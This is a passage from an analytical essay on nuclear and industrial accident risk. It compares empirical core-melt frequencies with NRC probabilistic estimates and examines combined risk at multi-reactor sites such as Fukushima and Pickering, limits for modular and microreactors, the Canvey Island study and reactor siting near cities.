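That comparison depends on the list of accidents. In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014), Ha-Duong and Journé found no authoritative public record and had to reconstruct one from the literature. Raju's list includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and an accident at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, but not the Scottish accident.

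In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors. They exclude the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent because it melted 50 kg of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes, and Greifswald because its fuel overheated without melting. They also leave out experimental and prototype reactors, mainly because these are small.

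The table shows how much this matters, with experience rounded to 15,000 reactor-years and Fukushima counted as one accident. It gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as were counted if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (which the NRC tried out as a goal in 1983) or 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 estimate).

| Accidents counted | Rate from the record | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
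|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 1 in 5,000 | 19% | 4% |
| 4 (Rose and Sweeting) | 1 in 3,750 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 6 (Raju) | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

A true rate of 1 in 10,000 is quite plausible with the shortest list but very hard to believe with Raju's. The shortest list seems better for this purpose, because a risk assessment normally counts core damage only when enough of the core is involved to threaten public health if the material escaped, and a few melted fuel elements would not qualify. Even so, the 1975 estimate looks too low on every list.

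Raju considers it a mistake to count Fukushima once, since each of the three reactors that melted down contributed its own years of operation to the record. He is right when estimating how many reactors will be lost. But the formula for the chance of at least one accident assumes independent events, so there Fukushima counts once.

### Learning, and the size of the worst accidents

If reactors have become safer, all these averages overstate today's risk. The evidence for improvement is modest because there have been only three severe accidents. Two happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the 16,000 or so since. If the accident rate had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance of a split at least that lopsided, and dividing the record just after Chernobyl exaggerates the contrast.

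Researchers therefore look at smaller accidents too. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as lesser incidents that escalated. In such a model,

severe accident rate = incident rate × chance that an incident escalates

so a fall in the number of incidents makes severe accidents rarer only if the chance of escalation does not rise.

Rose and Sweeting tested the incident rate with two lists. The rate in the *Guardian* newspaper's list of 16 events at power plants settled early at around 1 in 1,000 reactor-years and showed no learning effect. The rate in a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool fell from 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. The longer list has 54 American accidents, while the rate in other countries would predict about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants have more accidents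 or Americans report more of them, a problem Europe also had with its collision alerts.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, found clearer signs of learning. They estimated the cost of 216 events across the nuclear industry, including fuel plants and waste stores, and studied the 104 that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these costlier events fell sharply from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year.

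But the largest accidents were much costlier than expected from the pattern of the others. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total damage. The researchers call these outliers "dragon kings" and suspect that some accidents grow through mechanisms absent from smaller ones. With 388 reactors running, they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years.

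They also warned that building many new plants could offset the fall in the rate per reactor. At 0.003 events per reactor per year, 388 reactors have about 1.2 events a year that cost $20 million or more, and 1,000 reactors would have three.

These forecasts are fragile. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), by the same three researchers, had estimated a 50% chance of another Fukushima within 50 years and attributed nearly 60% of all damage to Fukushima alone. A later list from the University of Sussex puts Chernobyl first, at $259 billion against $166 billion for Fukushima. Because two accidents dominate the total, revising the cost of either one changes the estimates substantially. The fall in the number of moderate events is much better established, but it does little to reduce the total cost, since the ten costliest events make up 94% of it.

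### The NRC's answer

After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments gave much lower accident rates than the record did. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, started a project to respond. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reported that published estimates of the accident rate based on the record ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The highest estimate came from dividing Fukushima's three melted reactors by the 1,900 reactor-years of plants with similar containments.

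Their main objection is that such estimates treat all reactors as having the same design, site, operators and rules, with none of these changing over time. Recent risk assessments of 61 American reactors gave rates from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, a 25-fold range, with an average of about 1 in 20,000.

The objection is decisive when a regulator has to judge one plant, but it is weaker for a fleet total, because pooling unequal plants still measures their average accident rate. Changes in that rate over time are a harder problem. The world record also includes the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet-designed plant, so it may be a poor guide to a fleet with a different mix of reactors.

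Siu and colleagues also added up the calculated rates for all American plants, which gave a chance of about 0.5% a year, or 5% in ten years, of a core damage accident somewhere in the country. Studies from the mid-1990s had implied twice that. Siu and colleagues attributed the fall partly to real changes at the plants and partly to better modelling. Rose and Sweeting expected 0.7 core melts from 104 American reactors in 25 years, whereas a rate of 0.5% a year gives about 0.13 core damage accidents over the same period.

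The US accident record cannot settle the disagreement. One accident in about 3,840 reactor-years suggests a rate near 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year, but Siu and colleagues found that the record was compatible with anything from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The calculated average is well within that range.

The calculated rates are probably somewhat low, because they leave out sabotage and some effects of ageing, and because analysts cannot prove that they have listed every way a plant might fail. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues cite a finding that models of American plants missed 30% of the significant near-accidents between 2000 and 2010. If the models also missed 30% of the risk, the true rate would be about 1.4 times the calculated one. That would explain only a small part of the gap.

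### The fleet in 2026 and a fleet three times as large

The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts over 20,000 reactor-years of experience and three significant accidents. Dividing Rose and Sweeting's four core melts by 20,000 reactor-years gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000. The world still has roughly 440 reactors, about as many as in 2010, so at that rate the expected number of core melts over the next 25 years is 2.2. The years without a core melt since 2011 have lowered the estimate, but they are consistent with the earlier estimate of 1 in 3,700, which implies about a 25% chance of going that long without one.

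At the UN climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. If new reactors are about as large as existing ones, tripling would mean roughly 1,320 reactors in total. The table shows the accident risk from running each fleet for 25 years. In the last two rows, the 880 new reactors have a rate of 1 in a million, which is within the range that Siu and colleagues give for new designs.

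| Fleet and rate per reactor-year | Expected core melts in 25 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 440 reactors at the observed 1 in 5,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 440 reactors at the calculated 1 in 20,000 | 0.55 | 42% |
| 1,320 reactors at 1 in 5,000 | 6.6 | 99.9% |
| 1,320 reactors at 1 in 20,000 | 1.65 | 81% |
| 440 at 1 in 5,000 and 880 new ones at 1 in a million | 2.2 | 89% |
| 440 at 1 in 20,000 and 880 new ones at 1 in a million | 0.57 | 44% |

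Tripling the fleet would add almost nothing to the total risk if the manufacturers are right about their new reactors, but would triple it if those reactors are only as safe as the old ones. Some estimates are worse still. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes a calculated rate of one core damage accident per 1,400 reactor-years, or one every 1.4 years for 1,000 reactors, along with a warning that experience is too limited for reliable predictions.

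Tripling capacity with small reactors of 300 megawatts would take about 2,700 new units instead of 880. At the same accident rate per reactor, the new plants would have about three times as many accidents, although each would involve less fuel.

It will take a long time to learn from operating experience which row of the table is right. Showing with 95% confidence that the new reactors have a core-melt rate below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would require about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt. With all 880 in operation, that would take 68 years.

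## Several reactors on one site

Many nuclear plants have two or more reactors, and people living nearby are exposed to the risk from all of them, but the NRC's main accident guidelines apply to each reactor separately. According to the NRC history, since 1997 the agency's staff have judged proposed changes at existing plants partly against a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A large early release could kill people nearby before they have time to leave. If every reactor exactly met the core damage figure, a site with six would have a core damage accident every 1,700 years on average, and a site with twelve every 830 years.

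Adding up the reactors' core damage frequencies can overstate how often a site has an accident. Suppose each of two reactors has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and half of that comes from earthquakes that would damage both cores. The sum is 2 accidents per 10,000 years, but it counts each of those earthquakes twice. The site would have 1.5 accidents per 10,000 years, and a third of them would damage both cores.

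Adding up the reactors' risks can also give too low a figure, because analysts who study one reactor often assume that the neighboring reactor is working. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) notes that reactors can supply each other with power, cooling or compressed air, which reduces the risk at a single unit but may affect accidents involving several. If analysts assume that each reactor can borrow the other's generator, both estimates will be too low for a storm that disables both generators. The same applies to staff and portable pumps, which may be enough for one accident but not for two at once.

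Timing also matters. EPRI describes a flood inside a two-reactor plant that can destroy the electrical equipment of both units. An analyst who ignores timing will model both cores as failing the same way, although the staff who notice the water first might be able to save the other reactor.

### Fukushima

*On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) criticises American discussions of site risk for paying too little attention to accidents involving more than one core. Such an accident happened at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant with six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded it and left only one emergency generator able to supply power. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3, which had been running, melted over the next few days.

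If each of those three reactors had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, the chance of all three doing so in the same year would be 1 in a trillion. The actual chance was close to the chance of a tsunami high enough to flood the site.

The reactors also affected one another after the flood. A hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to reactor 2, and another at reactor 3 damaged the equipment they were using to pump seawater into reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, which exploded although that reactor had no fuel in its core. NRC analysts of site risk call an accident "cascading" if a fault in one reactor damages its core and then damages other reactors. Fukushima began with a common cause, but some of the later damage spread from reactor to reactor.

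Sharing equipment also saved two cores. Workers used the surviving generator, which belonged to reactor 6, to power reactor 5 as well. Separating every system to prevent failures from spreading would have made this harder.

### The NRC's study of a two-reactor site

In September 2011 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to study the risk from an entire site. The staff chose a plant with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a store of older fuel in dry casks. They carried out a Level 3 assessment, which estimates the chance of core damage, the amount of radioactive material that would escape and the harm to people off the site. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, only this kind of assessment can produce figures to compare with the agency's health objectives, which limit the risk from a plant to 0.1% of people's other risks. The NRC published a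 draft summary in May 2026, and its *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) describes the project as complete.

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe how the team estimated the chance of losing both cores. The team looked for anything that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes, shared power supplies, connected buildings, identical parts and common training. It found few shared systems. For each combination of failures that could damage one core, the analysts then estimated how often the other core would be damaged too:

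frequency of damage to both cores = M × P × (C + Q − C × Q)

where M is how often an event, such as a storm, affects the whole site, and P is the chance that this event leads to the given combination of failures in the first reactor. C is the coupling factor, the chance that the same failures also occur in the second reactor. Q is the chance that unrelated failures damage the second core after the same event. Subtracting C × Q avoids counting a case twice when both happen.

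The team set C at 0.2 for most failures of identical parts. It used 1 for some large groups of parts, earthquake damage to similar structures, and some operator actions, such as restoring power from the grid.

Suppose a storm cuts off grid power once in 400 years, a particular combination of failures damages the first core in one such storm out of 2,000, and Q is 1 in 1,000. The site then loses both cores once in 4 million years if the coupling factor is 0.2, and once in 800 million years if it is zero.

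The team estimated 12.5 core damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation for one reactor, and 1.3 that damage both cores. The frequency of damage to at least one core is therefore

12.5 + 12.5 − 1.3 = 23.7 per 100,000 years

or about one accident every 4,200 years. This is 1.9 times the figure for a single reactor, so simple addition is only about 5% too high. But if the reactors were independent, both cores would melt in the same year only once in 64 million years. The team's estimate is once in 77,000 years, about 800 times as often. For this site, addition gives a good estimate of how often accidents happen, but assuming independence badly underestimates how often two happen at once.

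Earthquakes account for 53% of the risk of losing both cores, and loss of the service water that cools essential equipment accounts for 25%. The table shows the team's results for earthquakes of different strengths, measured by ground acceleration (g is the acceleration due to gravity).

| Ground acceleration | Average interval between earthquakes | Chance that both cores are damaged | Share of the total risk of losing both |
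|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 g | 4,600 years | 0.06% | 1% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 g | 21,000 years | 2% | 6% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 g | 75,000 years | 14% | 14% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 g | 235,000 years | 47% | 16% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 g | 520,000 years | 90% | 13% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 g | 4 million years | 94% | 2% |

In a strong enough earthquake, a second reactor is almost certain to fail with the first. Most of the risk, however, comes from weaker, more frequent earthquakes that are still strong enough to damage both reactors.

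Cooper and Kuritzky consider their coupling factors cautious, so the chance of losing both cores is probably somewhat lower than they estimated. They also modelled the plant as it was in 2012, before it had the portable pumps and generators that American plants added after Fukushima. But they studied only one site, which has few shared systems, and the overlap could be much larger at a plant whose reactors share more equipment.

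#### Adding the spent fuel

Spent fuel has to stay under water in pools for years after it leaves a reactor. A companion paper, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examines an earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g that cracks the pools' liners and sloshes water out. Operators have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start cooling the reactor containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and staff. In weaker earthquakes the pools would not need refilling for many days, and in stronger ones nobody could refill them.

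The table gives the estimated risk from several parts of the site. The dose is the total for everyone within 50 miles, and the cancer risk is the yearly chance that a person within 10 miles dies of cancer caused by an accident.

| Source of risk | Cancer death risk per year | Expected dose per year (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor running, all hazards | 1 in 16 million | 27 |
| One reactor shut down or at low power, internal faults only | 1 in 71 million | 9.7 |
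| Spent fuel pools | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.52 |
| Both reactors damaged in a 1.1 to 1.5 g earthquake | 1 in 540 million | 0.94 |
| Both reactors and the pools damaged in that earthquake | 1 in 18 billion | 0.04 |

The worst version of the combined accident, with fuel recently moved to a pool, would expose people to 3.6 times the dose from the two reactors alone. The team estimated that any of the combined accidents it modelled would happen only about once in 32 million years, so this worst version adds little to the expected dose.

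The NRC originally planned to estimate "total site risk" in this part of the project, but the team did not calculate it. Cooper and colleagues explain that some inputs were missing, such as accidents involving one reactor and both pools, and that the total would not provide new insights. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes Susan Cooper making a similar point about "just adding" the risks of two units. That is a reasonable view for an engineer looking for weak points, but a regulator deciding whether a site is within a limit still needs the total.

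A rough estimate from the published figures puts the expected dose from two reactors and the pools at about 74 person-rem a year, twice the 37 for one reactor. Expected doses add up even when accidents are not independent. Early deaths from radiation do not, because they require a high dose in a short time, and two releases at once could kill people who would survive either one.

One of these reactors gives people within 10 miles a cancer risk of about 1 in 13 million a year, counting both operation and shutdown. The health objective for cancer is roughly 1 in 500,000 a year, so a site could have about 25 such reactors before reaching it. Together, those 25 reactors would have about one core damage accident every 320 years.

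After Fukushima, the NRC's staff asked whether the agency should consider a policy on property damage outside a plant, similar to its safety goals. According to the NRC history, its advisory committee, the ACRS, supported exploring such changes in 2012. In 2013 the commissioners decided only to update their cost-benefit guidance. A limit on contaminated land would probably allow fewer reactors on a site than the cancer objective does.

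### Pickering

The Pickering plant near Toronto has eight reactors, six of which were running in the 2010s. All eight are connected to one vacuum building, whose low pressure draws in the escaping steam if a pipe breaks in any reactor. This gives each reactor a large containment system, but if a disaster struck several reactors at once, the steam from all of them would have to fit in the same space.

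Ontario Power Generation, which operates the Pickering plant, compared each reactor's rate of large releases with a limit of 1 per 100,000 years. During licence hearings in 2013, Greenpeace and other critics argued that people around Pickering faced the risk from all the reactors together, and that reactors within the limits individually could exceed them as a group. If each of the six reactors had a rate of 1 per 200,000 years, for example, each would be at half the limit, but their combined rate would be three times the limit.

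The critics' basic point still holds, but adding the reactors' risk estimates might overstate the risk at a plant like Pickering. If an accident at several reactors overwhelms the shared vacuum building, analysts may include the same release in each affected reactor's estimate, so adding six estimates could count it six times.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission asked the company to assess the risk of the whole site. The company submitted its assessment in 2017, before its next licence renewal, and concluded that the risk was low. But Canada had no numerical limit on the risk of a whole site, so even a precise total could not show whether the plant passed.

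### Modular reactors

Whether a risk limit applies to each reactor or to the whole site matters much more for small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in factories and install in groups. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to twelve reactors. In June 2003 the NRC commissioners asked their staff for options that would require modular designs to account for the combined risk of several reactors.

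The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005) describes the staff's proposal that the combined risk of all new reactors on a site should stay within the health objectives, without counting existing reactors. If existing reactors already used 90% of an objective, new ones could use another 100%, and the neighbours would face almost twice the intended risk.

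Most of the committee also wanted limits on the frequency of accidents themselves. For new designs, they tentatively favoured a maximum of 1 in 100,000 a year for core damage and 1 in a million a year for large releases. The industry had already adopted the core damage figure as a design goal. The NRC's commissioners had applauded the goal in 1990 but declined to make it a requirement.

The members disagreed about what these limits should cover. Some wanted them to apply to all the new reactors on a site together. A company was then proposing the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor in packages of eight, so under this approach each module would have needed a core damage frequency of about 1 in 800,000. These members also thought that analysing one module alone might not be meaningful, because the modules could affect each other. Others wanted the same limit for each module, however many there were.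 They pointed out that a designer can make a module too small to contain enough radioactive material for a large release.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the aim is to limit the number of accidents or the harm they cause. The table compares four ways to build a 1,200-megawatt plant. It assumes that reactors fail independently and that a damaged reactor releases radioactive material in proportion to its power.

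| Plant | Rate per reactor for one accident per 100,000 years at the plant | Rate per reactor for the same expected release as the large reactor | Interval between accidents in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reactor of 1,200 MW | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 4 reactors of 300 MW | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 years |
| 16 reactors of 75 MW | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 100,000 | 6,250 years |
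| 240 reactors of 5 MW | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 100,000 | 420 years |

If the budget limits expected releases, the small reactors don't have to be safer than the large one, but if it limits accidents, each 75 MW reactor has to be 16 times as safe. There is a good case for limiting both, because even a core melt that releases little can disrupt lives and close other plants.

Suppose half of each 75 MW reactor's accidents come from common causes, events that destroy all 16. Each reactor then needs a rate of only 1 in 850,000 per year to keep the plant to one accident per 100,000 years, but about one accident in 17 would destroy every core on the site. Together the cores contain as much radioactive material as the large reactor, so small size offers much less protection against an earthquake that damages them all.

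The committee was clearer about the health objectives. It thought the risk to neighbours should logically include every reactor on the site, and that the NRC should not approve new reactors at a site that already exceeded the objectives. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, objected that this would block a safe new reactor beside a single old one but allow any number of old reactors at sites where nobody wanted to build.

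This is a strong objection. If an old reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year, a new one at 1 in a million adds 0.5% to the existing risk. Refusing the new reactor might even increase the danger, if the company would otherwise have closed the old one.

#### Limits for a whole plant

In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published a method that counts accidents per plant-year, so adding modules raises the calculated frequency. If a certain leak happens once per 1,000 years in each module, the designer of a twelve-module plant has to plan for one about every 83 years. The method, NEI 18-04, is for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The NRC endorsed it with clarifications in 2020.

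Designers compare each type of accident with a target that permits larger doses only at lower frequencies. They then add up the risk from all the accidents they have considered. According to the NRC history, the method sets two limits on the total:

- The average risk of early death within 1 mile of the site boundary must not exceed 1 in 2 million per plant-year.
- The average risk of death from cancer within 10 miles must not exceed 1 in 500,000 per plant-year.

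These limits avoid a gap that remains in aircraft certification, where regulators assume 100 failure conditions and do not add up the real ones. A designer using NEI 18-04 cannot meet the limits by dividing the risk among many types of accident or many modules. But the limits cover one plant, so if two companies build on neighbouring land, each can use the whole allowance.

The NRC's staff wanted to go further in 10 CFR Part 53, a new licensing rule for reactors of any type. Their drafts would have made the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time, according to White (2024) in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The alliance and the Nuclear Energy Institute argued for a more flexible rule. White objects that the requirement would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk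 assessment.

The commissioners rejected the requirement. Under the NRC's 2024 proposed rule, an applicant would instead propose its own comprehensive measure of risk, or a substitute for one, and show that its plant met it. Commissioner David Wright suggested that the measure could be the health objectives, core damage frequency or something new.

Letting designers of unusual reactors propose their own risk measure gives them useful freedom, but the choice of measure can decide whether anyone limits the total risk. A company that proposes a core damage frequency per reactor can add modules without changing the result, whereas if it proposes the risk to a neighbour from the whole plant, each module uses part of the allowance.

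In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to create a process for licensing microreactors and modular reactors in high volume. Faster approval of identical reactors makes a limit on their total risk more important.

#### Fleets of microreactors

Microreactors produce a few megawatts each, and companies hope to install them at mines, military bases and remote towns. A limit for each site would do little to control their combined risk, because most sites would have only one or two. A country that wanted 100,000 megawatts, roughly the capacity of today's American nuclear fleet, would need about 83 reactors of 1,200 MW or 20,000 of 5 MW. If each reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, the large reactors would have a core damage accident every 1,200 years on average and the microreactors one every five years. Each microreactor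 would need a frequency of 1 in 24 million per year to match the large reactors' combined accident rate.

A fleet of 20,000 microreactors would quickly provide evidence about each reactor's safety. Fifteen accident-free years would give 300,000 reactor-years of operation, enough to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate was below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The 83 large reactors would need 3,600 years to show the same. But showing that the microreactors had reached 1 in 24 million would also take 3,600 years.

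## Siting hazardous plants: neighbouring sources and nearby populations

One company usually runs all the reactors on a nuclear site, so a regulator can ask that company about the total risk. An industrial district can contain a dozen plants with different owners, and each owner may meet every requirement while nearby residents are exposed to the combined risk from all the plants. The British government faced this problem in the 1970s at Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary, which had about 33,000 residents.

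### Canvey Island

By 1973 two companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had permission to build oil refineries on Canvey Island. The island already had a British Gas terminal for liquefied natural gas and two tank farms, and there were refineries and chemical plants nearby on the mainland. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of the British Parliament, two roads led off the island and met at a single roundabout. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, protested in 1974 with what he called the longest back-bench speech in over a century, and the government held a public inquiry into whether to withdraw United Refineries' permission. The inspector recommended withdrawing it, and one of the assessors wanted a study of the total risk in the area, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would spread to others.

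HSE began that study in 1976 and published it in June 1978. Safety specialists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority did most of the technical work. They visited each plant, worked out what could go wrong, estimated how likely each accident was and how many people it would harm, and added up the results. They also covered ships, pipelines, and road and rail tankers. None of the companies had systematically examined accidents that might harm people off site, so HSE could not have calculated the total by adding up the companies' own figures.

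Dunster reported the totals in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* when he was deputy head of HSE. The figures in the table are chances per million per year.

| Plants included | Risk of death for a person nearby, before improvements | The same, after improvements | Chance of an accident killing more than 1,500, before improvements | The same, after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
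| Existing | 530 | 130 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Existing and proposed | 920 | 140 | 2,910 | 400 |

Under the companies' original designs, the new plants would have raised both risks by more than 70%. But the team found many ways to make the area safer, such as building higher containment walls around tanks, installing water sprays to dilute escaping hydrogen fluoride, and emptying a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas. With these changes, the risk to a person near the existing plants would fall by three quarters, and the new plants would add only 10 per million to it. HSE concluded that the existing plants could stay and the new ones could go ahead.

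Braine called this a "lunatic conclusion". He could not see why a promise to make his constituents safer should be a reason to bring in new hazards. He had a good point. HSE could require the improvements from existing firms anyway, under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, so the enlarged complex, at 400 per million, should be compared with the improved existing plants alone, at 300, rather than with the original 1,700. The new plants would therefore raise the risk by a third. That might still be worthwhile if the country needed the refineries, but Braine reported that British refineries were running at only 67% of capacity.

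Even after the improvements, neighbours would have faced a risk of 130 per million, which also exceeds the limit of 100 per million that HSE later set for a single plant. The team attributed about a third of the total risk to the gas terminal. If that share applies to individual risk, the terminal imposed about 43 per million, so every plant could have met the limit on its own even though their combined risk exceeded it.

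#### Criticisms and the second study

Braine also said that figures for an area nine miles long hid the danger to families living beside the terminal, though a minister replied that the team had assessed five separate places on the island. He objected that HSE had left out an appendix by British Gas about gas explosions, and had ignored how people would behave if thousands tried to leave by one route. Hansard (1979) also records the objection that the team had not considered sabotage. In January 1979 the IRA had blown up a storage tank on the island, though the tank happened to be empty. Leaving out sabotage seems the most serious gap, since an attacker, like an earthquake, can strike several plants at once.

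HSE commissioned more work and published a second report in 1981. According to the engineering handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, critics of the first report had mostly objected to its methods and the size of its estimates, and the second report used revised methods and found somewhat lower risks.

In its 1992 document, HSE derived from the second study a benchmark for the most risk a local community should tolerate, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 people. It assumed that an accident killing three times as many should be three times as rare, which puts the limit for 1,500 deaths at 1 in 15,000. The first study's estimate for the improved plants was 1 in 3,300, more than four times as high. The comparison is rough, because elsewhere in the document HSE gives the same 1 in 5,000 figure for 1,500 "casualties", which may include the injured.

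Officials then used Canvey to judge other places. A committee studying the transport of dangerous substances divided Canvey's risk by the tonnage handled there and multiplied the result by the tonnage handled in all of Britain. If the risk exceeded that level, officials were to check that companies were taking every reasonable precaution. The committee could not decide whether the level should also be a national limit. It would have been a strange limit, because the total risk allowed would double whenever trade doubled.

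#### Who had to act

HSE calculated the total risk but could not hold any single party responsible for it. It could order each firm to make its own plant safer, but the Port of London Authority controlled the ships. Local councils and the Environment Secretary decided what could be built, and HSE only advised them. Five months after the first report, HSE advised the council to refuse new development within 1 km of the gas terminal, an area that already had 8,000 residents and four schools. The council replied that if the danger was so great, the terminal should go.

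The inquiry reopened in 1980. The inspector agreed with HSE that the proposed refinery would add comparatively little risk, but he thought it wrong to leave the terminal so close to people's homes without a foolproof means of protecting them. According to Hansard (1981), Environment Secretary Michael Heseltine ordered a full inquiry into the terminal and postponed a decision on the refinery. An inquiry into one company's new plant had thus put another company's existing plant in doubt, as often happens when risks from several sources are added together. Neither refinery ever opened.

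New South Wales Government planners made a similar calculation for the plants around Botany and Randwick in Sydney, and considered their combined effect on nearby housing.

### People who move closer

Societal risk can also grow without new plants, because people move nearer to existing ones. HSE advises British councils on new buildings near hazardous sites, and its 1992 document gives the example of a supermarket. If someone living permanently at the location would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a shopper who spends two hours a week there faces a risk of about 1 in 8 million, which is trivial. But the shop has customers whenever it is open, so an accident during those hours could kill hundreds.

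HSE therefore counted other buildings as equivalent numbers of houses. A shop or pub with 100 people at its busiest counted as ten houses, and so did a hotel with only 25 guests, since people sleep there. By 1992 HSE had assessed over 5,000 such proposals in 15 years. It acknowledged that each one added very little to the national risk, but that together they would add a significant amount if uncontrolled. It still set no limit on the national total, whereas Dutch officials set numerical limits on societal risk at industrial sites.

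### American reactors near cities

American regulators tried to keep reactors away from densely populated areas. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 siting rule, 10 CFR Part 100, requires two zones around each reactor. The owner must control all activities in the inner zone, called the exclusion area, and be able to remove anyone from it. People may live in the outer zone, called the low population zone, if there are few enough of them that officials could protect them in an accident.

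To size the zones, the applicant assumes that a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the core and calculates the resulting doses. A person at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours, or at the outer edge of the low population zone until the radioactive cloud has passed, may receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body. The nearest town with more than about 25,000 residents must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone.

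The doses are calculated for a single hypothetical person, so a better containment building shrinks both zones and allows a reactor closer to a city. Under the rule, very large cities may need more distance, but it gives no figure. NRC guidance partly filled this gap by discouraging sites with more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance up to 20 miles. At that density, about 630,000 people live within 20 miles of the site.

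Two older plants were in much more crowded places. Indian Point was about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan, with more than 15 million people within 50 miles, and Zion was on Lake Michigan about 40 miles north of Chicago. After Three Mile Island, the NRC gave both sites special attention because so many people lived nearby. But the commissioners refused improvements at Indian Point that their own technical experts had recommended and that a Los Angeles Times article defended.

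The 1962 rule does little to add up the risk from neighbouring reactors. If an accident in one would not start an accident in another, the applicant sizes the zones for each reactor separately. The applicant must assume simultaneous releases of radioactive material only if the reactors are connected. From the mid-1970s the two working reactors at Indian Point had different owners, Consolidated Edison and the New York Power Authority, and the regulator could apply the rule to each without requiring either to assess the reactors' combined risk.

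The NRC also could not stop a city from growing towards a reactor. Its rules give the owner control of the exclusion area, but local governments decide how the land beyond it is used. Britain's councils, by contrast, had HSE's advice on each new building.

#### A reactor in Central Park

Commissioner Bernthal's objection to the 1986 safety goals, that a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet them, was about population.

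The health objectives limit individual risk, so the number of neighbours does not affect whether a plant meets them. Cox (1982) observed that the contours on the risk maps engineers draw around chemical plants likewise depend only on the hazard, not on where people live. A reactor that imposed exactly the permitted cancer risk would cause an average of one death every 50 years at a rural site with 10,000 people within 10 miles, and ten deaths a year at a city site with 5 million.

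A real reactor would probably be much safer. The reactor in the NRC's study of a two-reactor site imposed a cancer risk of about 1 in 13 million a year. In Central Park, it would still cause a death every two or three years on average, compared with one every 1,300 years at the rural site.

Regulators have good reason to limit individual risk. If they limited only total deaths, they could allow a very dangerous plant beside a single farm, and the farmer has as much claim to protection as anyone in Manhattan. But this is an argument for having both kinds of limit. No company could have built a reactor in Central Park, because the siting rule kept reactors away from towns of 25,000. Bernthal's Central Park example shows that the safety goals depended on that separate rule to protect large populations.

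#### Smaller distances for advanced reactors

The NRC has since loosened its population guidance for new designs. Its staff proposed the change in 2020, the commissioners approved it in 2022, and the revised guidance came out in 2024. An applicant may now apply the limit of 500 people per square mile only out to twice the distance at which a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident. If the dose falls to 1 rem 2 miles away, the limit allows about 25,000 people within 4 miles. If it falls to 1 rem inside the site fence, no density limit applies outside the fence.

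The rule about towns still applies, but it does little to restrict siting when the zones are small. If the low population zone ended 300 metres from a reactor, a town of 25,000 could begin 400 metres away.

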